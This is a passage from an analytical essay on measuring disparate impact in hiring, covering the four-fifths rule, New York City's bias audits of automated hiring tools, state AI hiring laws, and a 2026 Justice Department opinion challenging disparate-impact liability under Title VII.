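In the earlier example, the employer selected 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants. The balanced error is 0.425, below the limit of about 0.456, so the disparity counts as disparate impact under the definition.

An analyst can also use the result in reverse, to certify data without seeing the hiring model. Suppose an employer plans to select 35% of minority applicants, and the best possible method of guessing race from the data still has a balanced error above 0.456. Then no selection rule that uses only those data can produce a ratio of 0.8 or less at that selection rate. In practice the analyst never knows the best possible method, so the certificate's reliability depends on how close the analyst's own method comes to it.

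The test becomes strict when an employer selects few people. At a minority selection rate of 2%, the limit is 0.4975, so data fail if they can be used to predict race only slightly better than a coin toss. Employers use screening software most where applicants greatly outnumber jobs, and most résumés contain some clue to race or sex. Many data sets would therefore fail even though the employer's actual selections were equal. A failure shows only that someone could build an unequal rule from the data. Like the ratio, the test does not measure whether the information is related to the job.

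### What researchers have done with the ratio since

The definition spread much further than the certificate, and researchers still routinely report the ratio. Barach uses the ratio while arguing that it gives an employer too little to act on. A ratio of 0.60 across 10,000 decisions does not identify the people the software treated unfairly.

Barach's program replaces each person's protected traits in the data with those of the advantaged group, scores the person again and checks whether the decision changes. On the census data, a reviewer who looked at the 5% of decisions the program ranked highest would find 55% of the people who lost a favorable result because of those traits, compared with 6% for a reviewer who chose cases by group membership. The method works alongside a group ratio and could help an employer that has missed a threshold find out why.

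Others have proposed a different number. Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, object that the impact ratio takes no account of qualifications, so an accurate and job-related test can fail it. Their Objective Fairness Index compares how often a model errs in favor of each group. For one group, they calculate:

(unqualified people selected − qualified people rejected) ÷ all applicants in the group

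They then subtract the second group's result from the first's to get the index. If the model makes no mistakes, the index is zero, however unequal the selection rates are. The widest range they accept is −0.3 to 0.3, and they recommend a narrower one where better predictions are possible.

This index is closer to the question of business necessity, but its threshold has problems. Briscoe and Gebremedhin illustrate the index with a small example based on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which a city discarded a promotion exam because of its results by race. Discarding the exam gives an index of 0.22, which they count as bias even though it falls within their threshold range of −0.3 to 0.3. They derived that range from the spread of the index over all possible combinations of correct and mistaken decisions, which doesn't show how much bias is harmful or unlawful.

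The index also requires someone to know which applicants were qualified. An employer can observe how well its hires perform, but it rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have performed.

### What New York City makes employers calculate

New York City chose the simpler measure. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set the detailed requirements in a rule, which AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* reproduces.

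If a tool selects people or sorts them into classes, an independent auditor must calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses a scoring rate:

scoring rate = people in the category who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ all people in the category

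The employer must publish the rates and ratios on the employment section of its website, along with the number of applicants in each category, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still give that category's size and rate.

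Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, that the law does not "require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without violating that law. Other discrimination laws would still apply, and the department refers complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

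New York's experience therefore tests whether a standard measurement works in practice, but it can't show directly what would happen if employers had to meet a threshold.

The drafters could also have avoided a weakness in the measurement itself. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that comparing groups at the median can miss differences elsewhere in the scores. They work for Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for those interviewed is 0.25. An earlier draft of the rule compared average scores, which Filippi and colleagues also considered unreliable.

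### What employers published

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 students to look for the published audits as if they were applying for jobs. In October and November 2023, the students searched for up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report. The sample consisted largely of employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it does not represent the whole city.

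These counts do not reveal how many employers broke the law, because the law may not have applied to the rest. The law covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgment. Two employers can therefore use the same program, and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

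For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits or had other expertise in them. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said software vendors and large employers had lobbied for the narrow definition.

Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.80. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Auditing the Audits*. They collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.80.

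Most of the difference may come from what each team counted. The earlier study had about 30 ratios per report, so its nine low ratios could have come from as many as nine of its 13 distinct reports. An employer with many categories has many chances of a low ratio, particularly in small groups. Anyone using 0.80 as a pass mark would have to decide whether one low ratio among 30 counts as a failure.

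Neither study shows how common low ratios are in the software that employers use, because employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. Auditors in the interview study mentioned clients who had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that removed a report with ratios below 0.80 in two demographic areas, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

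### How much the published ratios can tell anyone

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several, applicants with missing data outnumbered the rest. They calculated how much the missing data could change each result. For example, an employer's software might select 50% of white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants (45%), a ratio of 0.90, while the race of another 100 applicants is unknown. If all 100 were Black, the ratio would fall to 0.60 if the software rejected them all and rise to 1.27 if it selected them all.

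When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the missing people belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the missing people resembled the other applicants in race and sex, the figure would be 28%.

The source of the data raises further doubts. The rule lets an employer rely on an audit that pools many companies' results if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The companies need not have hired for similar jobs or used the same pass mark. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, as happened in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor gave fictional applicants random scores, so the audit could not show anything about how the tool treats real people.

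Auditors also applied the city's formula in different ways, though it consists of a single division. Dividing by the highest group's rate can never give a result above one, yet 54% of the audits contained such a result, usually because the auditor had excluded some group when choosing the highest rate. This is a problem for the view that a formula removes discretion. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out a larger gap in the rule, which does not specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process that includes it.

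The city missed many of the faults. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the city has since ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

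Even when the calculation is easy, somebody still has to confirm that the employer used the right data and published the right figures, and in New York almost nobody did.

### States that regulate without a number

State governments have mostly extended their discrimination laws to software without adding a threshold. Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers at Nelson Mullins, describe amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on January 1, 2026. Employers must give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and may not use it in ways that discriminate, whether in intent or effect. They also may not use ZIP codes as a substitute for a protected trait.

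California's Civil Rights Council took a similar approach in regulations that took effect in October 2025. Employers must keep data from automated systems for four years. If an applicant sues, the quality of the employer's bias testing and its response to the results can count as evidence. In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate impact rules that cover automated hiring tools. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring. The legislature later postponed the Act's start date from February to June 2026.

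None of these measures sets an impact ratio that a hiring tool must reach. Four states wrote rules for software without one, which weakens the claim that law needs a number before it can deal with software. But these rules don't help an engineer decide whether a ratio of 0.83 is acceptable. A company in California knows that careful testing may help it in court, but not what result to aim for.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. In December 2025 he signed an order setting up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He singled out Colorado's law, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects.

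An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress would have to override it, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Title VII expressly leaves state discrimination laws in force unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids.

A state that adopted a compulsory ratio would probably be more open to such a challenge than Illinois or California, because an employer could argue that the state was making it select people by race. New York City's law is safer on this point because it only requires figures. But the December order also objects to state laws that compel AI companies to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment, and that objection could apply to a duty to publish audits.

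### Whether better drafting would fix it

Critics of numerical rules can point to New York, where a company that has to publish a ratio has a reason to choose data that make the ratio look good or to avoid the audit. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." The auditor said they would never do this, but the city's guidance would do little to prevent it, since an employer may limit the data to a certain region or period as long as the published summary discloses the limit. Another auditor's client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because half the population is.

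Supporters of thresholds can reply that the city wrote a bad law. Most of the faults trace back to a particular drafting choice, and researchers have suggested how to change it:

| What went wrong | What the city's law allows | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Employers treat their tools as exempt | Coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the output | Cover any tool that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data (Wright and colleagues) |
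| Audits are hard to find, and new ones overwrite old ones | Each employer posts its own | Have the agency keep a public archive, and require registration before use (Gerchick and colleagues) |
| Ratios don't match real selections | Auditors compare scores at the median | Report disparities across the whole range of scores (Gerchick and colleagues) |
| Missing data may hide a disparity | Auditors only count the people with missing data | Publish the range of possible ratios (Gerchick and colleagues) |
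| Hiding a bad result can be safer than publishing it | No ratio is too low, and none protects the employer | Set a minimum ratio (Wright and colleagues) |

The last problem, and the one most relevant to thresholds, is that an employer with a bad ratio may lose less money by paying the fine than by publishing. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.60 would help the plaintiffs. An employer that publishes 0.90 gains no legal protection. Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum, even one that is "fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". If a good ratio also gave some protection from lawsuits, employers with good results would want to publish them, but the law would also need inspections because employers with bad results would still want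 to hide them.

The reply is convincing on coverage, archives and missing data, where a clearer rule would remove the opportunity to avoid the law. It is weaker on the choice of data. As Wright and colleagues note, researchers have long found that a measurement becomes less reliable once decisions depend on it, especially near the cut-off. New York's employers had no cut-off to meet, but most of the auditors in the interview study said they still had to address the four-fifths rule to satisfy clients. With a compulsory minimum of 0.80, a company with a ratio of 0.79 would have a much stronger reason to try a different six months of data.

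An agency could prevent this by choosing the period and the jobs itself and checking the employer's figures against the original records. It would need access to those records and people who understand them. During the period the Comptroller reviewed, New York's department did not consult the city's technology office when it decided whether a company might have broken the law.

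## The view that penalising unequal outcomes pushes employers towards quotas

A company that has to reach an impact ratio of 0.80 can choose its data carefully or change whom it hires. The employer in the earlier example hired 100 of 200 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.70. If it still fills 135 jobs but gives four of them to Black applicants instead of white ones, the selection rates become 48% and 39%. The ratio rises to 0.81, and the gap falls from about 2.5 standard deviations to about 1.5. Rejecting those four white applicants because of their race is disparate treatment, though they will probably never learn the reason.

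An employer can obey the law by paying for a validity study and defending it in court, or by abandoning a test that picks good workers. Either costs more than an unwritten quota, which leaves few traces. The argument that the law pushes employers towards quotas doesn't depend on judges being unfair or plaintiffs winning often. An employer that fears the expense of a lawsuit has an incentive to use a quota even if its test is lawful.

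A better threshold wouldn't remove the incentive to use quotas. An employer can use a published threshold to work out how many candidates to swap, and a cautious employer may swap more to be safe if there isn't one. Supporters of this view therefore mostly want to limit liability for disparities, however they are measured.

### From *Watson* to Executive Order 14281

O'Connor and three colleagues shared this worry in *Watson* but thought strict standards of evidence would be enough to address it. White repeated it for a majority in *Wards Cove*, writing that quotas would be the "only practicable option" for many employers if plaintiffs could start a case with raw workforce statistics. Scalia went further in 2009, in a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. He doubted that the disparate impact provisions were compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and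 predicted that the "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later.

The Supreme Court came close to that question in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit accused the state of approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black neighborhoods and too few in white suburbs. Gail Heriot and Peter Kirsanow, two members of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, filed a brief against disparate impact. They argued that Congress had meant the 1991 Act to benefit minorities and women, so the Act should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and would probably fail it.

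In Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), the Supreme Court held five to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. But Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that "serious constitutional questions" might arise if a statistical disparity alone led to liability. One of his safeguards was a "robust causality requirement", under which the plaintiff must show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. This protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create".

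Suppose hiring software forwards half of the white applicants and half of the Black ones, and interviewers then hire 20% of the white finalists and 10% of the Black finalists. The overall impact ratio is 0.50, but the software caused none of the disparity. A plaintiff would have a case against the interviews but not the software. Understood this way, robust causality adds little to Title VII, which already requires plaintiffs to tie the disparity to a particular practice.

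President Trump turned the worry into federal policy in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281. In a passage that the Justice Department later quoted, he objected to a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination where there are "any differences in outcomes in certain circumstances" between groups. His description fits the case law poorly, because most courts want a disparity that chance can't easily explain, and an employer can still justify it, as Madison did with its physical test. But the order's wording may fairly describe how a nervous employer sees the law, and the argument about quotas depends on what employers fear.

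### The argument of the June 2026 opinion

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted and applied them. The question went to the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Its head, T. Elliot Gaiser, answered on June 9 that they were not. His reasoning in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) runs as follows:

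1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment and does not guarantee equal results. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law is not unconstitutional merely because it burdens one race more than another.
2. Nearly every job qualification affects some groups more than others. An employer that must answer for unequal results therefore has to watch its racial numbers, and may change its decisions because of them. New Haven did so in *Ricci* when it discarded a promotion exam.
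3. The government may not discriminate by race, and it may not press other people to do so for it. If Title VII pushes employers into racial decisions, the government is discriminating indirectly.
4. When one reading of a statute would raise serious constitutional problems and another is "fairly possible", lawyers and judges should choose the other.
5. Title VII should therefore forbid only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

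Gaiser thinks white and male employees can bring disparate impact claims too, but that this would not remove the pressure to balance the numbers.

Gaiser's model for the last step was *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court decision on the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended to forbid certain discriminatory results. The Court held that a state is liable only if the circumstances support a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, presented Gaiser's opinion as a call for the justices to "update" *Griggs* in the same way.

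*Griggs* is an awkward case for Gaiser, because the employees won even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. He answers that this finding was doubtful, because Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced its new tests on the day Title VII took effect. His suspicion is reasonable, but the Court did not rely on it, because Burger accepted the finding.

### What plaintiffs would have to prove

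Gaiser proposes three limits on disparate impact claims and says the Constitution requires all of them.

Gaiser would make business necessity much easier to prove. An employer would only need to show that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Courts would presume that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are job-related, and only a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness" could lead to liability. The presumption would cover the graduation requirement and two aptitude tests over which Duke Power lost *Griggs*, the case that created the doctrine. Gaiser's test resembles White's in *Wards Cove*, but even White's asked whether a practice served legitimate goals in a significant way.

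The plaintiff would also have to show, from the complaint onwards, that the practice caused the disparity and that "external factors" did not. Gaiser doesn't explain how to treat a practice that passes on an existing inequality. Black men in North Carolina were much less likely than white men to have finished high school, and Duke Power, the employer in *Griggs*, had not caused that gap. If unequal schooling counts as an external factor, almost nobody could challenge a diploma requirement. If the test is whether the employer's rule turned a gap in schooling into a gap in jobs, the employees in *Griggs* would still meet the requirement. The same ambiguity would arise with a model that scores education and work history. Pleading the cause in detail would be especially hard for applicants such as Derek Mobley, who have no data on anyone else when they sue.

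Finally, the plaintiff would have to identify a less discriminatory alternative that works equally well, taking account of its cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer would win. Under the statute, a plaintiff needs an alternative only after the employer has proved business necessity, but Gaiser would require one in every case.

This last limit conflicts with Gaiser's earlier claim that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. Under the limit, an employer could be liable for refusing a neutral substitute whose main advantage is a smaller racial disparity. If the employer adopts the substitute for that reason, it seems to do what Gaiser condemns. He could reply that refusing a costless change is evidence of discrimination, which the law may then correct. That reply would not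 help an employer comparing two tests before anyone has sued. Gaiser's limits would make O'Connor's "Hobson's choice" rarer but would not eliminate it.

### No mention of the four-fifths rule

Much of the opinion attacks the Uniform Guidelines, and Gaiser concentrates on validity studies. He counts 34 "essential" requirements for documenting a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. An employer may pay for a study and then have to pay lawyers to defend it. He concludes that the EEOC's approach works as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate".

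Gaiser never mentions the four-fifths rule, although he cites the paragraphs of the Guidelines immediately before and after it. This omission weakens one part of his argument. The Guidelines do not require a validity study where there is no adverse impact, and Gaiser answers in a footnote that virtually every practice has "at least some adverse impact" on some group. Virtually every practice may produce some difference, but under the four-fifths rule the agencies generally disregard a difference if the ratio is 0.80 or higher. An employer with a ratio of 0.90 would therefore usually need no study, even though its hiring is some way from proportional.

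The four-fifths rule could also have helped Gaiser's argument, because it gives employers a precise target. In *Isabel*, Memphis lowered its pass mark to try to reach it. Gaiser also makes a better point in his footnote, that an employer has to sort its applicants by race before it can know whether it has a problem. Any threshold requires this, because someone must calculate the ratio.

### Two meanings of "functionally equivalent"

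Gaiser uses *Watson* selectively. He takes from the plurality the requirement to isolate a particular practice, the "myriad of innocent causes" behind a disparity and the relevance of an alternative's cost. He does not use the passage about mathematical formulas, and he cites *Wards Cove* instead of O'Connor for the danger of quotas. He also takes O'Connor's words on cost from *Wards Cove*, but Congress set that decision aside on alternatives in 1991, so the words now have only the authority of four justices in *Watson*.

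Gaiser also borrows a phrase from a part of *Watson* that did have a majority. He writes that an easy business necessity test lets a court decide whether a policy is an innocent business decision or the "functional[] equivalent to intentional discrimination". In his view, the court hears the employer's reasons and then judges how likely it is that the employer meant to discriminate.

O'Connor wrote that the doctrine rests on the premise that some practices "adopted without a deliberately discriminatory motive" may operate as the functional equivalent of intentional discrimination. Gaiser omits the quoted words, which changes the meaning. The full passage describes employers that had no such motive. The equivalence lies in the practice's effect on the people it excludes, so a company could show that it acted in good faith and still lose.

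Gaiser's reading has some merit. It requires only a likelihood of intent, not proof, so disparate impact would still cover some cases where intent can't be proved. An unjustified practice with an obvious alternative is also often suspicious. But his test would not cover the "subconscious stereotypes and prejudices" that O'Connor gave as a reason for extending *Griggs* to discretionary decisions, or many faults in software. Suppose a model lowers the scores of women who took parental leave, and nobody at the company has noticed. Neither the employer nor the engineers intended this, so there may be no intent to infer. Under the majority's reasoning in *Watson*, the company would still have to justify the scores.

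### The replies

In November 2026, law professors Pauline Kim of Washington University and Olatunde Johnson of Columbia published a reply to Gaiser's opinion. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they accuse Gaiser of inventing a conflict with the Constitution by misdescribing how disparate impact cases work. They argue that the statute does not require racial proportionality, because an employer may keep a practice with unequal outcomes if it can justify the practice. In their view, the law's purpose is to get employers to remove arbitrary barriers, and the opinion "offers no evidence" that the law forces anyone to discriminate.

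Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes a July 1 response from a group of former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang. Gaiser describes Title VII as a "motive-based" law, but since 1964 it has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. The former officials object that he relies on Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and leaves out the majority opinion, which explained how the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact fit together. They also distinguish *Callais*, which concerned states drawing voting districts by race. They add that disparate impact law is "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated hiring systems for unjustified barriers.

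These critics have the stronger argument about the statute. In 1991 Congress made it unlawful to use a practice that "causes a disparate impact" without adequate justification, and did not mention motive. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) makes a similar point about what Congress intended.

The constitutional question is more open than the replies suggest. The majority in *Ricci* expressly declined to decide whether a legitimate fear of disparate impact claims could ever justify racial decisions under the Constitution. *Callais* also shows that the present Court will read a law about results as a law about probable intent. Kim and Johnson may well be right about 50 years of precedent, but their argument could still fail if the justices change it.

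### Have employers adopted quotas?

Gaiser supports his claim about employers with court decisions and cites no survey, hiring data or study. Apart from *Ricci*, his main example is *United States v. Brennan* (2011), a dispute over custodian jobs in New York City schools. After the federal government sued over the city's hiring, the city gave some minority and female workers extra seniority. The Second Circuit found that these steps were "explicitly race- and sex-based" and violated Title VII.

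Both cases support the view, because they show public employers making racial decisions in response to disparate impact claims or the fear of them. But neither case involved a hidden hiring quota, and in both the courts ruled against the employer's response. The cases also don't show how private companies usually behave. Nor do McGee's and Scalia's remarks about quotas at the oral argument in *Watson*, since McGee was arguing for the bank and Scalia offered only an impression.

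Some evidence weighs against this view. More than half of the New York City audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one ratio below 0.80, and employers still published them. If the four-fifths rule governed employers' decisions as strictly as the quota argument implies, one would expect fewer such audits. But the audits measured software, and recruiters could have reduced the disparities later in hiring.

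Critics are therefore right that Gaiser has not shown that the law "structurally compels" discrimination. Quotas could still be common, because an employer with an illegal quota will not report it. Researchers could look for quotas indirectly. If many employers hired to meet the four-fifths rule, their impact ratios for hiring would cluster just above 0.80, with unusually few just below. Researchers would need applicant and hire counts for each group at many companies. The Uniform Guidelines require many employers to keep these records, but the EEOC now plans to drop that requirement.

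### What federal agencies have changed

The EEOC has stopped investigating cases that rest on disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes a June 2026 national enforcement plan that prioritises disparate treatment because it is "inherently" more egregious. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democratic president, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that may contain biases.

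In late June the EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, which Gaiser had also called unconstitutional. The EEOC announced that it voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately. Gaiser had criticized similar advice on background checks.

Other agencies have also retreated. CBS News reported that in December 2025 the Justice Department ended disparate impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs with federal funding. On July 31, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

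According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), one planned EEOC rule would rescind the part of the Uniform Guidelines that interprets Title VII, including the standards for validity studies. The agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. A separate proposal, which must first go through public comment, would end the record-keeping duties. By October 20 the EEOC had sent a rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360. The Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, stay in force until a final rule takes effect. That rule would withdraw only the EEOC's version, since other federal agencies adopted the Guidelines too.

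The commissioners also voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by job category, sex, race and ethnicity. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, quotes the agency's argument that the reports may have the effect of "promoting, rather than reducing, discrimination". This fits the quota argument, because an employer that never counts its workers by race can't balance them by race, but such an employer also can't discover that one of its tests excludes a group for no good reason.

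### What an agency opinion cannot change

The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch and can't amend a statute or bind a court. Section 2000e-2(k) still requires employers to justify a practice that causes a disparate impact, and only Congress can repeal it. The Supreme Court could reinterpret it or strike it down, but has done neither.

The Uniform Guidelines never had the same force. The EEOC itself says that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, records and reporting. Courts have consulted the Guidelines because they found them useful, and some may continue to do so after a rescission. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) also notes that the agency cannot remove disparate impact liability on its own. The threshold of about two standard deviations comes from court decisions, so rescinding the Guidelines would not affect it.

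Employers might even lose some protection without the Guidelines, which describe how to validate a test and when the agencies will generally not act against an employer. The same statute would still apply, but employers would have less advice on how to comply. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that lawyers and labor economists don't regard the opinion as permission to stop monitoring the effects of selection tools.

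Applicants can still sue. *Mobley* continues, and Gaiser expressly excluded age discrimination law from his opinion, so he did not address the age claim that more than 15,000 people have joined. States can also enforce their own laws, including the rules on automated hiring in Illinois, California and New Jersey.

The EEOC's withdrawal will still matter in practice because the agency can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit, whereas a private applicant may spend years trying to get them. The women shut out by the trucking company's test got relief because the EEOC took up their case. Some people with similar complaints will now have no practical way to prove that their legal rights were violated.

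### The admissions case before the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court may soon say more about unequal effects in a case about schools, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which it agreed to hear on October 19, 2026. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, describes the dispute over four selective middle schools in Maryland. The school district began to consider poverty at applicants' schools, and the share of Asian American students then fell. A group of parents sued in 2020, arguing that the policy, though neutral on its face, was designed to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans.

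The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case because Asian American students were still doing better than their share of the applicants would predict. The Supreme Court will consider whether a group that says a neutral policy targets it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

Whether a policy appears to disadvantage a group can depend on what its results are compared with. Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants, and a new policy cuts its share of a fixed number of places from 50% to 35%. The group is still overrepresented relative to the applicant pool, but it has lost three of every ten places it used to get. The Fourth Circuit compared results with the applicant pool, and a ruling for the parents could let plaintiffs rely on a comparison with the old policy.

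The parents allege intentional discrimination by a public body, so the Court can decide their case without ruling on Title VII. The decision could still affect employers, as Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests. When an employer replaces a test to reduce a disparity, another group's share of the jobs usually falls. If that fall helps to prove intentional discrimination, adopting a less discriminatory alternative becomes riskier. If the school district wins, employers would have a stronger argument that they may consider results when choosing between neutral tests. Either way, the justices could rule on which comparison to make without saying how large a disparity has to be.

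## Whether a single number captures a meaningful disparity

Supporters of a fixed threshold think that a court or regulator can choose a number that separates the disparities that matter from the rest. Supporters of case-by-case judgment deny it. Arithmetic can test part of this disagreement, because the impact ratio and the standard-deviation test often give opposite answers about the same results. They do so in every row of this table:

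| Results | Impact ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| A shop hires 10 of 20 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| A national chain hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women | 0.96 | 2.8 |
| 98 of 100 white candidates and 90 of 100 Black candidates pass a test | 0.92 | 2.4 |

### The shop, the chain and the test

The shop's ratio is far below 0.80, but 30 applicants are too few to show whether the shop discriminated. If it had chosen its 13 new employees from those applicants at random, three or fewer would have been Black about 26% of the time.

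The chain's ratio of 0.96 would not normally interest a federal agency. But so many people applied that chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 210 times. Something else probably explains the gap, though that could be a difference in experience. If a tenth as many people had applied and the chain had hired at the same rates, each woman's chance of a job would have been the same, but the gap would have been only 0.9 standard deviations.

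Whether the chain's disparity is trivial depends partly on what one counts. A woman's chance of a job was two percentage points lower than a man's, a difference few applicants would notice. But if the chain had hired women at the men's rate, it would have hired 200 more.

The disparity in the test results looks larger when one compares failure rates instead of pass rates. The Black pass rate is 92% of the white pass rate, but Black candidates failed five times as often, at 10% compared with 2%. Both comparisons are correct, and the First Circuit faced the same choice between them with Boston's hair tests. The standard-deviation test gives 2.4 either way, because the difference is eight percentage points in both comparisons.

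The 0.80 threshold allows a much larger percentage-point gap when most candidates pass than when few do. If 98% of white candidates pass, the ratio stays at or above 0.80 until more than a fifth of Black candidates fail, which allows a gap of almost 20 percentage points. If an employer selects only 2% of its white applicants, the ratio falls below 0.80 when the Black selection rate is just under 1.6%, a gap of about 0.4 percentage points.

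An analyst could avoid some of these problems by reporting a range around the ratio. By the usual approximation, a 95% confidence interval for the shop's ratio runs from about 0.21 to 1.70, which is compatible with either severe exclusion of Black applicants or a large advantage for them. The chain's interval runs from about 0.93 to 0.99, so its disparity is probably real and almost certainly small. A judge could see from these ranges how large each disparity might be and how good the evidence is, but would still have to decide whether a ratio of 0.96 matters.

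*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) compares two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. The ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.67 at both firms, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the adverse impact would be against men. Raghavan and Kim rightly say that the disparity means more at the larger firm. But even there the gap is only about 1.6 standard deviations, so a court that required two would reject both claims. The strength of statistical evidence increases gradually with the number of applicants, while any cut-off reduces it to a yes or a no.

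### The criticism that O'Connor cited

Critics noticed the faults of the four-fifths rule almost at once. Shoben (1978), in *Differential Pass-Fail Rates in Employment Testing*, called it an "ill-conceived resolution" of the problem, as quoted in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (2001). In her view, the rule ignores sample size and considers only the ratio of two pass rates, neglecting the difference between them. Pass rates of 2% and 1% give the same ratio, 0.50, as pass rates of 80% and 40%, although the first pair differs by 1 percentage point and the second by 40.

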